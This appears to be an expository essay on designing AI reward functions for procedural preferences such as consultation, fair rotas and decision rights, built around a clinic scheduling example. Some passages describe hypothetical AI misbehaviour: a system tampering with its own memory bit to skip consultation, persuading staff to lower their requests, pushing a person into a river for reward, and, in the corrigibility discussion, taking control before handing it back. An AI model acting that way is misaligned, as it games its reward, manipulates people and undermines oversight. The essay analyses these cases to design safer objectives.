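Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient test for whether a suitable Markov reward exists in any finite environment. The test compares each acceptable policy with those that differ from it by a single action, and turns the comparisons into linear inequalities about the reward. Any solution to the inequalities is a reward function that works, and if there is no solution, no suitable Markov reward exists. But a reward that works at one clinic may not work at another. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward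 that suits them all.

### When a Markov reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a designer's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent them. They start from preferences over histories and over gambles between histories. Four of their five axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory:

- The designer can compare any two options.
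- The preferences don't go round in a circle.
- Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better (the independence axiom).
- Between a better and a worse option, some gamble on the two is exactly as good as any option in the middle.

These four are enough to give every history *h* a utility *u*(*h*). The designer can then reward each step *t* by the amount it adds:

reward for *t* after *h* = *u*(*h* followed by *t*) − *u*(*h*)

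Adding up these rewards cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the utility of the whole history. A history-dependent reward can therefore represent any preference about procedures that satisfies the four axioms, but it may require a memory of everything that has happened.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. If the same step *t* comes before two histories *A* and *B*, the difference in utility between them has to change by a factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, that doesn't depend on *A* or *B*:

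*u*(*t* then *A*) − *u*(*t* then *B*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)]

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. The discount factor may then vary from step to step.

The wish to be asked once breaks the fifth axiom. Ignoring delay, if a good rota is worth 10 and being consulted is worth 1, then *A*, "ask, then publish", is worth 11 and *B*, "publish", is worth 10. Adding a questionnaire before each makes both worth 11, because asking twice adds nothing. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0, so γ(ask) must be 0. But a factor of 0 would mean that nothing after a questionnaire matters, so a good rota would be no better than a bad one once the system has asked. Bowling and colleagues trace the counterexample with two actions to the same axiom. Memory helps because it makes the first and second questionnaires different steps.

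### Fairness over several years

Some procedural complaints build up over time, like a nurse's complaint about working three Christmases in a row. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. In the first, country A gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then country B gets the same. In the second, each country gets 10,000 a month for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but halfway through the first, A has all of its doses and B has none.

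They therefore let a designer choose when to judge fairness: only at the end, at regular intervals, or at every step. Each judgement uses a measure of how well everyone has done so far, such as the number of doses received. They proved that a finite memory can track this measure if and only if it takes a finite number of values and a finite automaton can determine which value each history leads to. This is much the same limit as for reward machines. It may not matter in practice, because a counter of the Christmases someone has worked, for example, can stop at 50.

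Learning is the larger difficulty, because a clinic has only one Christmas a year but many possible tallies. Alamdari and colleagues reuse each experience by calculating what the reward would have been with other tallies in memory. They tested this in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step and has to share 100 among five customers, who are not always at the counter. The system trained this way learned to share more fairly than those that learned only from what actually happened.

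*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving events less weight as they age, which keeps the memory bounded however long the system runs. For example, the clinic could multiply each nurse's tally by 0.8 every year and add 1 if the nurse works at Christmas. The tally can then never exceed 5. Working three Christmases in a row brings it from 0 to 2.44, and after five Christmases off it falls to 0.80. The nurse may not agree that the five Christmases off make up for most of the three worked.

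### Weighing process against outcome

A process term trades consultation against the quality of the rota at a fixed rate, but a clinic might want a different rule. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce a rule for combining several separate scores only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum.

Suppose the manager judges each policy by the worse of its two scores, so that neither the rota nor the staff's treatment suffers too much:

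| Policy | Quality of rota | Consultation | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the staff | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Consult endlessly | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Compromise | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The manager prefers the compromise, but no weighted sum puts it first. With a weight of *w* on the rota and 1 − *w* on consultation, the compromise always scores 5, while the other two options score 2 + 8*w* and 10 − 8*w*. Those two scores add up to 12, so one of them is always at least 6. The same theorem rules out putting consultation strictly first and using the rota to break ties, or requiring a minimum of consultation as a constraint.

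Skalse and Abate also show that a Markov reward can't add diminishing returns to an existing one. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists would model this with a curved function of the total reward. But if the discount factor is at least 0.5, a second Markov reward that ranks all trajectories in the same order as the first can only stretch or shift the totals. Memory helps here too, because a system that tracks its total so far can receive less for each further gain.

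These theorems require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to pick out the best. Skalse and Abate defend this standard against the objection that it is too high, arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments. If the clinic's system ends up with the third-best policy, it matters whether the reward ranked that policy above the fourth-best.

### Why a coin toss never wins

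Giving a system memory never makes a lottery better than every deterministic choice. In any state, the system can maximise its expected return by taking the action with the highest expected return. Memory only adds more states in which to do this, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. Suppose two nurses, Ana and Bo, have equal claims to Christmas Day off. A coin toss between them is worth the average of the two choices, so it can't be worth more than the better one. A reward that depends on the entire history doesn't change this, because a trajectory in which Ana gets the day off looks the same whether the system picked her at random or would have picked her every time.

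The simplest solution is to make the random draw an event. The clinic draws a name from a hat at a staff meeting, the detector reports the draw, and the reward machine adds *d* to the reward for a rota that follows it. The best policy is still deterministic, since the system always calls for a draw, but the result is random. The draw has to happen where the system can't control it, because if the system ran the draw privately and only announced the winner, a fair draw and a fixed one would leave the same record.

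Another option is to score the probabilities themselves. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective, and a key difference between them is whether the system averages before or after it applies a formula. This matches the earlier choice between judging fairness by people's results and judging it by their chances. Suppose the day off scores 1, going without scores 0, and the designer multiplies the two nurses' scores. If the system averages last, every policy gets 0. If it averages first, and Ana gets the day with probability *p*, the objective is

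*p* × (1 − *p*)

This is highest at *p* = ½, so the best policy is a fair toss.

Subramani and colleagues proved that objectives that average over trajectories before scoring the result can express some goals that no reward on individual trajectories can. One such goal is to give an event at least some minimum probability, with no preference for raising it further. For example, a clinic might want every nurse to have at least a 40 per cent chance of getting the day off. If it rewarded the system whenever Ana got the day off, the system would always score higher by raising her chances, even above 40 per cent.

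In regularised reinforcement learning, the designer adds a term that depends on the system's probabilities for its actions. A bonus for randomness, for example, makes an even split between Ana and Bo strictly best. But the same term applies in every state, including those where nobody wants a lottery. With a standard bonus based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and a weight of 1, the system chooses each of two options with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its return. A rota worth 2 less than the best would then have a probability of

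1 / (1 + *e*²) ≈ 0.12

The clinic would get a fair draw for Christmas Day and an inferior rota about one time in eight.

No practical formalism is best for everything. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, suits a rule such as "never publish until everyone has been asked". But a formula is either true or false of a trajectory. If neither the environment nor the system's choices are random, a formula can't rank a good rota with consultation above a good rota without it, and both above a bad rota. Subramani and colleagues found that reward machines, temporal logic and regularised learning can each express something the other two can't. They suspect that the formalisms general enough to cover everything are too hard to optimise in practice. Their comparison leaves out policies that depend on history, though they expect many of the results to carry over.

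### What would have happened otherwise

People who want a real say want their answer to be able to make a difference. Suppose a nurse can ask for either 27 December or 2 January, and compare a system that listens with one that has already made up its mind:

| | She asks for 27 December | She asks for 2 January |
|---|---|---|
| Listening system | She gets 27 December | She gets 2 January |
| Deaf system | She gets 27 December | She gets 27 December |

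If she asks for 27 December, both systems produce the same trajectory: a question, an answer and a rota that grants her request. Any reward based on that trajectory must be the same for both, no matter how much of it the system remembers. A refusal doesn't distinguish them either, because the record is the same whether the system weighed her request against a colleague's or never read it.

Over many rotas the designer can do a little better, because staff don't always ask for the same thing. Suppose the system earns 10 for giving the nurse the day she wants and predicts her wish correctly with probability *q*. Guessing earns 10*q* on average, while asking, waiting one step and following her answer earns 9.5. Asking is therefore better only while *q* is below 0.95, and its advantage shrinks as the system gets better at predicting what staff want. A process term for asking would keep the system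 sending questionnaires, but it wouldn't give the system any more reason to act on the answers.

Subramani and colleagues prove a more general version of this limit. Even an objective that depends on the probability of every trajectory gives the same score to two policies that differ only in situations that never arise. If the nurse is certain to ask for 27 December, any such objective scores the listening and deaf systems equally. To tell them apart, the designer has to examine the policy itself, for example by giving a copy of the system a different answer and checking whether the rota changes.

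A decision right raises the same problem. If the nurse picks Christmas Eve from a list of two days and gets it, the trajectory doesn't show whether she could have had New Year's Eve instead. Skalse and Abate call tasks that depend on what is possible modal tasks. Their example is the instruction that a system should always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does. They define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the rules by which the environment changes.

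They prove that for any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal one. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward makes no real use of the environment's rules. At the clinic, the designer could list all the states in which a nurse's choice would take effect and reward the system for staying in them, but the list would become outdated as soon as the booking software changed. Calculating what a person could do from a model of the environment avoids the need for a list.

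Modal rewards depend on the environment's rules and not on the system's own policy, which suggests building the nurse's decision right into the environment. She could enter her choice in a form that writes directly to a part of the rota the AI system can't edit. The designer can then tell from the state whether she has that right. If her choice went to the system instead, and the system decided whether to honour it, her right would depend on what the system would do.

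### The objection that some reward fits anything

Showing that some reward expresses a process preference proves very little, because any behaviour maximises some history-dependent reward. One such reward assigns 1 to whatever the system would do after each history and 0 to everything else. A reward like this exists for a system that ignores its staff as well as for one that consults them eleven times. Even Markov rewards can do this in simple cases. Skalse and Abate point out that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward.

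The objection is right about explaining behaviour after the fact. Someone who watches the clinic's system and concludes that it "must value consultation" has learned nothing if the same method would have explained any other behaviour too. But a designer needs to write the reward before knowing what the best behaviour is. The all-purpose reward is useless for this, because writing it requires a complete list of what the system should do after every history.

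Such a list would also be impossibly long. With ten possible events at each step, there are 10^20 histories of 20 steps, whereas one bit of memory only doubles the number of states. It therefore helps a designer to know how much memory a preference requires. A preference for being asked before publication requires one bit, and one for a fair share of Christmases requires a counter for each nurse. If a preference required the full history, no one could write down the reward or learn it from a realistic amount of data.

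In *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes draws a related distinction that doesn't depend on the mathematics of rewards. A system with preferences over future states chooses between two courses of action by comparing how the world would be after each is finished, usually long after. A system with other kinds of preferences can also consider what happens along the way. Byrnes applies this distinction to corrigible AI systems, which let people correct them or switch them off. The goal "Humans will eventually wind up in control" is about the future, and a system could achieve it by taking control now and handing it back later, a plan that the goal "Humans will remain in control" rules out. In the clinic example, the equivalent of the first goal is to have the staff's views on file by January, which a questionnaire sent after Christmas would satisfy.

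Byrnes suggests that a system could score each plan both for its results and for how well it fits a concept such as "humans will remain in control". A commenter objects that preferences over trajectories can encode anything, that earlier work on corrigibility already used rewards over histories, and that the proposal must be stated mathematically before anyone can judge it. Byrnes admits having no way to formalise such concepts and later became somewhat more sceptical of the approach. A rule such as "ask before publishing" is much easier to formalise, because it refers to two events that a detector can recognise.

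Another commenter objects that the distinction breaks down because future states contain records. If a logbook lists everything that happens, a preference about the process becomes a preference about the logbook's final contents. Byrnes answers that this works only if nobody can tamper with the logbook, since a system that has preferences about the entries and can change them will do so. The memory bit works like a logbook with one entry. If the clinic's system can set the bit itself without using up a step, it can skip the questionnaire, publish immediately and get 11 instead of 10.45.

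## Paying for good process or requiring it

A reward machine can record whether the clinic's AI system asked the staff before it published the rota, but the designer still has to decide how much this counts against the quality of the rota. Let *O* be the average outcome reward that a policy earns, and *P* its average score for process, here the share of staff it consults. The designer can combine them in three ways:

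- With a weighted process term, the system maximises *O* + *wP*, where the weight *w* is the amount of outcome reward that full consultation is worth.
- In a constrained Markov decision process, it maximises *O* subject to *P* ≥ *c*, where *c* is a floor. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards.)
- With a lexicographic order, it finds the policies with the highest *P* and picks the one with the highest *O* among them. The designer can also reverse the order, so that *P* only breaks ties between equally good rotas.

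Some invented figures show how far the results can differ:

| Policy | Staff consulted | Value of the rota |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0% | 96 |
| Send a questionnaire and wait a week | 90% | 92 |
| Wait until everyone has replied | 100% | 60 |

If full consultation is worth 5 points, the weighted totals are 96, 96.5 and 65, so the system sends the questionnaire. It also sends the questionnaire with a floor of 90 per cent. If consultation has strict priority, the system waits for the last reply, and if the rota has strict priority, it publishes at once.

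Under Skalse and Abate's formal definition, a constraint ranks policies below the floor by process alone and policies that reach it by outcome alone. If the floor is consulting 90 per cent of the staff, a system that has reached it has no reason to ask one more person, even if asking would not worsen the outcome.

### The price inside a constraint

A constraint seems to avoid putting a price on consultation, but it contains one. The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to maximise an unconstrained formula, the Lagrangian:

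*L* = *O* + λ(*P* − *c*)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative when the constraint is a floor. For a fixed λ, the term λ*c* is a constant, so maximising *L* is the same as maximising *O* + λ*P*, with λ as the weight *w*.

Suppose that consulting a share *p* of the staff lowers the rota's value to 100 − 20*p*², because the last people are the hardest to reach. With a floor of one half, the system consults half the staff and the rota is worth 95. A multiplier of 20 leads to the same policy, since 100 − 20*p*² + 20*p* is highest when *p* is ½. The multiplier also equals the rate at which the rota's value falls as the floor rises at that point, so raising the floor from 50 to 51 per cent lowers the value by about 20 × 0.01, or 0.2.

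This is why economists call the multiplier a shadow price. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes it as the value of one additional unit of a constrained resource. If the constraint makes no difference, the shadow price is zero. This happens, for example, when the system must consult at least 50 per cent of the staff but would consult 60 per cent anyway because their answers improve the rota.

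The designer doesn't need to know the price in advance. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard rule for adjusting it:

new λ = max(0, λ − η × (recent *P* − *c*))

The price rises when the system falls short of the floor and drops when it exceeds it, and η controls how fast the price changes. In the example, the system consults 25 per cent of the staff at a starting price of 10. With η at 20, the price then rises to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, approaching 20. *CLAUSE* (2025) uses such prices in a system that searches a knowledge graph under separate budgets for the facts it examines, the steps it takes and the text it processes. Each price is the gain in accuracy from loosening one budget by one unit.

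Weights and floors behave differently when circumstances change. If the rota's loss from consultation doubles to 40*p*², a system with a fixed weight of 20 consults only a quarter of the staff. A system with a floor still consults half, and the multiplier on the floor rises to 40. The designer therefore has to decide whether to fix the weight on consultation or the amount of it.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a broad class of policies, weighted and constrained problems lead to the same set of best trade-offs. But a designer can't always replace a required minimum with a weight in the reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show this with an agent that has to divide its time between several places. In a clinic version of their example, a system spends each week improving the rota, consulting the day staff or consulting the night staff, and it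 must give each staff group at least a third of its weeks. A week on the rota earns 1. If consulting either group earns more than 1, the system never works on the rota. If both earn less, it never consults anyone. If both earn exactly 1, every division of its time earns the same, so the reward doesn't favor divisions that meet the requirement.

They solve this by adjusting the reward for meeting each requirement while the system is in use, and by including those rewards in the system's state. The reward for consulting a neglected group then rises until the system consults it, so the rewards serve as a record of who has missed out. They prove that this meets every requirement in the long run, with an outcome close to the best possible, though a group such as the night staff may have to wait a while to be consulted.

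### When a better rota outbids consultation

In the table of three policies, the questionnaire scores highest by half a point. If publishing at once gave a rota worth 97, the system would publish without consulting the staff. This may be right, since people who value consultation at 5 are better off without it when it makes the outcome more than 5 points worse for them. It would be a mistake if the weight on consultation is too low or the system overestimates the rota's value.

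A fixed weight becomes too low when the stakes rise. If every rota value doubles, publishing at once outscores the questionnaire, 192 to 188.5. In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, participants valued a decision right roughly twice as much when the payoffs doubled. A weight that grows in proportion to the stakes would keep the questionnaire ahead.

Overestimates are harder to avoid, because a system that compares thousands of possible rotas picks the one with the highest estimated value, and that estimate is more likely than most to be too high. The system can therefore skip consultation because of an error as easily as for a real improvement.

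### A good average that hides bad treatment

Much of the recent work on such constraints concerns language models. Developers often train these by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward learned from people's comparisons of answers. A variant called Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) also learns a separate harmfulness score, and maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harmfulness score below a limit.

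Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that when a safety limit applies to the average cost of a model's answers, safe answers can make up for unsafe ones. Suppose an answer is unsafe if its cost is above zero, and a model's two answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. In one of their experiments, the starting model already met the limit on average, but nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the limit on the average did not make it safer.

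At a clinic with 50 staff, a floor of 90 per cent lets the system leave five people unconsulted. It will leave out those who are hardest to reach, such as night staff, agency nurses and people on sick leave, because that saves the most effort. If the floor applies to the average over several rotas, the system can also consult everyone in March, when few people mind which days they get, and skip more than five at Christmas.

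Bowling and colleagues use an example to show that constraints on averages can violate the independence axiom, so that mixing in a third option reverses a preference. The same can happen at the clinic if the floor is 50 per cent. Plan A consults 60 per cent of the staff and gives a rota worth 80 points, while plan B consults 40 per cent and gives one worth 95. Only A meets the floor, so A is better. Now suppose the clinic follows A or B only half the time, and otherwise follows plan C, which consults everyone and gives a rota worth 70. With A, the clinic averages 80 per cent and 75 points, and with B, 70 per cent and 82.5 points. Both mixtures meet the floor, so the one with B is better. No reward function can reproduce this reversal, however much history it takes into account, because expected reward always satisfies the axiom.

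Peng and colleagues' remedy is to set negative costs to zero before averaging. The two answers then cost 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 breaks the limit. In their experiments, this reduced the number of unsafe answers even when the average had been acceptable from the start. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead applies the cut-off after averaging, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. It defends this choice on the ground that enforcing the limit on every possible answer would make training depend on the worst case and become brittle. This is a serious difficulty for a language model, which can produce an enormous number of answers. A clinic with 50 staff can simply check whether the system has asked each of them. It can replace the single floor with one for each person *i*:

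*P*ᵢ ≥ *c* for every *i*

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrain the whole distribution of costs. They want the trained model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost. Their training constraint adds up improvements across the distribution but ignores any deterioration, so it encourages this result without guaranteeing it. They can also give the worst cases more weight. Their models were less harmful than those trained with Safe RLHF and about as helpful.

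Even a perfect version would not be enough for the clinic, because a distribution doesn't record who is in which part of it. Skipping a different five people each year produces the same distribution as skipping the same five every year.

### What strict priority gives up

A lexicographic order that puts consultation first does not let a good rota compensate for poor consultation. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for such orders and notes that they have a practical advantage over constraints because the designer needn't know in advance what level of safety is attainable. But in the clinic's table, putting consultation first lowers rota quality by 32 points to consult the last 10 per cent of the staff, and the system would accept the same loss to consult the last tenth of a per cent.

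Something similar happened in one of their tests, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares and was pushed in a random direction on one step in ten. One lexicographic agent was the safest of all but earned no reward. Two other lexicographic agents earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of their competitors. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier lexicographic methods could also fail to reach the goal, and propose fixes.

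Skalse and colleagues relax the order with a tolerance, treating scores as equal when they differ only slightly. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the clinic's system sends the questionnaire and gets the rota worth 92. However, some of their algorithms apply the tolerance to every action, so small losses can add up to as much as the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.95, a tolerance of 0.01 can lead to a total loss of up to 0.2.

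Putting the rota first, with a tolerance, may suit the clinic better. If the system treats rotas within 4 points of the best as equal, it again sends the questionnaire. But it would also accept a rota 4 points worse to get a single extra reply.

In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) train language models to put harmlessness or honesty before helpfulness. A model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and then learns from pairs in which the preferred answer is safer, or equally safe and more helpful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates a strict order, because nobody can fully optimise a large network for one goal before starting on the next.

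Their results also show why a strict order may be undesirable. On one set of risky prompts, their method raised the harmlessness of Llama-3.1-8B from 8.22 to 8.85 and its helpfulness from 6.09 to 6.22, as rated by another AI model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised harmlessness to 9.79 but lowered helpfulness to 3.20. A strict order that puts harmlessness first would rank the fine-tuned model higher, though few people would want to use it.

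### Giving a choice to those who want it

All three objectives need a process score, and a score that treats everyone alike can do harm. In the experiment by Freundt and colleagues, 53.8 per cent of people would pay to choose for themselves and 27.1 per cent would pay not to. If each person's outcome is worth 100, having the choice is worth 13.6 on average to the first group and −8.8 to the second.

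| Who gets the choice | Gain for people who want it | Loss for people who don't | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 13.6 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| Only those who want it | 13.6 | 0 | 7.3 |

(With the rounded values of 14 and 9, the last two averages are 5.1 and 7.5.)

Sorting people correctly is therefore worth about 2.4 per person more than giving everyone the choice. If finding out what each person wants costs more than that, the clinic should skip the sorting. The benefit may be somewhat smaller, since only 21.8 per cent of the participants with the most consistent answers would pay not to choose.

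The system could try to save money by guessing. If it classifies a share *a* of each group correctly, the average gain is

7.3*a* − 2.4(1 − *a*)

This exceeds 4.9 only if *a* is above about 75 per cent. The available clues are unlikely to be that good. Freundt and colleagues found that men and people more willing to take risks would pay more to choose, but other characteristics explained little, and standard questionnaires about autonomy didn't help. The clinic would have to ask people directly, which takes time and gives those who dislike choosing another choice to make. It could instead assign everyone a day and let them change it, so people who don't want to choose can ignore the offer.

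Individual differences matter more when choice makes the rota worse. Suppose giving one person a choice lowers the outcome by 6 points. A designer who assumes everyone values choice at the average of 4.9 will offer it to nobody. Offering it only to the group that values it at 13.6 produces a net gain of 7.6 for each of them, or about 4.1 averaged over all staff.

Measuring value by these sums assumes a pound is worth the same to everyone. A surgeon can afford to offer more than a receptionist for the same choice, so a clinic that decides by willingness to pay will tend to favour its best-paid staff.

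### Paying twice for the same thing

People may want a say because it gets them a better rota. If so, the outcome reward already counts part of the value of consulting them. Suppose a nurse would give up 8 points to be consulted, 5 because she expects a better rota and 3 because she values being asked. The process term should then be 3, because the outcome reward already includes the other 5. If the designer sets it at 8, consulting her earns the system 13 points, 5 through the rota and 8 through the process term. The system will then consult her even when doing so loses 10 points elsewhere, though she values it at only 8.

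This determines which of the measured values a designer can use. Freundt and colleagues removed the instrumental value of choosing, so their 5 per cent can go into a process term. American workers would give up 9 per cent of wages to set their own schedules, but that figure includes instrumental benefits, so it can't go into the process term.

The designer can also make the opposite mistake and subtract a benefit that the outcome reward doesn't cover. A score based on past requests doesn't credit learning about a wedding that isn't on file, and a score for this year's rota doesn't cover the protection that staff expect from a habit of consultation in future years. The designer should therefore subtract only what the outcome reward measures. If those benefits are missing, improving the outcome reward is better than enlarging the process term, since a larger process term would reward questionnaires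 that reveal nothing useful.

A shadow price of zero means that the outcome reward alone already leads the system to consult enough to meet the floor, so no process term is needed to reach that level.

### Preferences based on mistakes

Some process preferences depend on false beliefs. A nurse may want a manager to approve every rota because she thinks the manager catches errors, even though the manager signs without looking. A similar belief may partly explain why cursory human review reassured people in the experiments on AI judges.

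The case against honouring such a preference is that the nurse wants a rota without errors, and the signature doesn't give her one. She would probably withdraw her request if she knew the facts. Paying for the signature also rewards the clinic for keeping her misinformed and uses money that could fund a real check.

But someone has to decide that the nurse is mistaken. A system that saves time by skipping approval is a poor judge of whether approval is useless, and she may have information it lacks, for example that the manager remembers who has a sick parent. Even if she is wrong, her worry is real. Overruling people on the grounds that the system's judgment is better is also the kind of treatment many of them object to.

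A reasonable compromise is to correct the nurse's belief about the manager's approval and then ask her again. If she would give up 6 points for approval before she learns how it works and 2 points afterwards, the lower figure is the better estimate of how much she values it for its own sake. The information should come from someone who doesn't benefit from her changing her mind. Until she has it, the clinic has good reason to keep the approval if it is little trouble. It has even better reason to make the manager read the rota.

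Correcting people's beliefs may not eliminate the preference. In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, most people valued the right to decide even though few seemed to believe that being in charge made them luckier.

### Procedures as rights

Giving a procedure a finite weight also means that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose being heard before a disciplinary decision is worth 10 points to a receptionist, and skipping the hearing saves each of her 49 colleagues 0.3 points of inconvenience. Together they gain 14.7 points, so skipping the hearing gives the higher weighted sum. Many people would say her colleagues' convenience shouldn't count against the hearing at all.

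*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that many ethical theories give some claims this kind of absolute priority. It proposes ranking requirements for AI systems in levels, so that no gain at a lower level can justify a breach at a higher one. For example, a robot told to fetch coffee by car must not kill anyone on the way.

Rights also protect people from a system's errors, because the system can't override them even when it overestimates the benefits of doing so. They provide security too, since staff who know that the system will always ask them can plan around it. If the system instead weighs asking them against other benefits, it may stop asking in the year they need it most.

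The main argument against absolute rights is that upholding them can still do harm. If half the ward falls ill, waiting for everyone's views on the new rota could leave patients without a nurse. Rights can also conflict, as when one nurse's right to a hearing delays the notice that another is entitled to. Much also depends on how an absolute right is defined. If "consulted" just means that the system sent a message, the system can satisfy the right without reading any replies.

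These objections are strongest against a right to as much consultation as possible, which the system can never fully satisfy. If the right is only to be asked one question and have a week to answer it, the system can meet it and then concentrate on the rota. This is closer to Huang and colleagues' verbal definition of priority, in which the first goal has to reach a threshold before the second counts.

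The clinic could therefore treat a few such procedures as floors for each person, with a stated exception for emergencies, and give any further consultation a weight. Staff should be able to waive the right, since some would rather not be asked. The manager can still check the shadow price of each floor. If the week's wait lowers rota quality far more than anyone expected, the clinic could keep the right and send the questionnaire a week earlier.

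## Rewards that protect people's own choices

Even if a clinic guarantees every nurse one question and a week to answer it, its AI system can use that week to talk her out of asking for Christmas off. If the system is rewarded for the share of requests it grants, it can do as well by persuading staff to ask for less as by finding a better rota. Two families of objectives address how a system influences people. Path-specific objectives remove the reward for changing what people want. Empowerment objectives reward a system according to how much people's own actions still determine what happens.

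### No reward for changing people's wishes

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. The staff's wishes are delicate in this sense, because nobody can list everything a nurse ought to want, and a well-aimed message can change her wishes.

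They use a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. At the clinic, one route runs from the system's action to the rota and on to the reward. Another runs from the action to the staff's wishes and on to the reward, and without it the system has no incentive to control those wishes. A path-specific objective closes this second route by judging each action against the wishes that staff would have had after some default action:

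path-specific reward = reward for the actual rota, given the wishes staff would have had by default

Suppose the default is to publish the standard rota without comment, and staff would then make 20 requests.

| Action | Requests made | Requests granted | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the standard rota | 20 | 12 | 60% | 60% |
| Search for a better rota | 20 | 15 | 75% | 75% |
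| Talk staff out of the other eight requests, then publish the standard rota | 12 | 12 | 100% | 60% |

Persuasion gets the higher ordinary score, but the better rota gets the higher path-specific score. Staff can still change their minds. A nurse who hears about a colleague's sick parent may offer to work, and the system has no reason to stop her, but persuading her to offer would not raise its score. Asking people what they want still raises the score, because the system learns from their answers and makes a better rota.

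The designer has to estimate the default wishes. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how wishes usually develop, or assuming that they stay the same. They tried the last option in a small test, where an agent could take a long path for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take a short path for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushed the person in, while the path-specific agent planned as if the person would stay on the path, so it took the long way. But if it pushed the person in by accident, it then took the short path. A clinic system like this would also benefit from having discouraged a nurse by accident.

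The method's main weakness is side effects. In a second test, a simulated recommender system showed articles to users who became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in their tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate state must be stable, meaning unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. A nurse's wish for a holiday off may well fail this condition. If she doesn't get Christmas off three years running, she may stop asking, even though the system got no reward from discouraging her.

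*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit that would cover such cases. It caps how far people's preferences can shift from those they would have developed under a baseline policy, both in total and in any single step. The clinic could use the manager's old way of writing rotas as its baseline, but it would have to estimate what staff would have wanted under it. Path-specific objectives face the same difficulty. When a decision has effects over several steps, experiments alone generally can't identify the effect along one route, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

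Neither method gives any credit for consultation. A system that never speaks to the staff is unlikely to talk them out of anything.

### Measuring influence in bits

Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens later. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Let *A* be the person's action and *S* the later state. The mutual information between them is

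*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the later state, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Both are in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Empowerment is the largest *I*(*A*; *S*) that any way of choosing actions can produce.

Suppose a nurse can request either 27 December or 2 January, and makes each request half the time:

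- If the system always grants her request, *H*(*S*) is 1 and *H*(*S* | *A*) is 0, so her empowerment is 1 bit.
- If it grants her request nine times in ten and otherwise gives her the other day, *H*(*S* | *A*) is about 0.47, which leaves 0.53 bits.
- If it gives her 27 December whatever she asks for, her empowerment is 0.

Unlike any reward on a single trajectory, empowerment depends on what would have followed from each possible request, so it can distinguish a system that responds to requests from one that doesn't.

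Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, explain why the definition uses the largest value of the mutual information. If 99 of a form's 100 boxes led to 27 December and one led to 2 January, ticking boxes at random would give a mutual information of only about 0.08 bits. But the nurse could get either day by picking the right box, so the maximum correctly gives her 1 bit.

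### Helping without knowing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used empowerment to train assistants that aren't told what a person wants. In one simulation, blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move them. When an assistant inferred the goal from a short list that included it, the person always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When the real goal was missing from the list, the success rate fell to 55 per cent, partly because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. With the empowerment assistant, the person always reached the goal but needed 4.8 steps. If the clinic's system has correct information about what staff want, using it will probably work better than keeping every option open.

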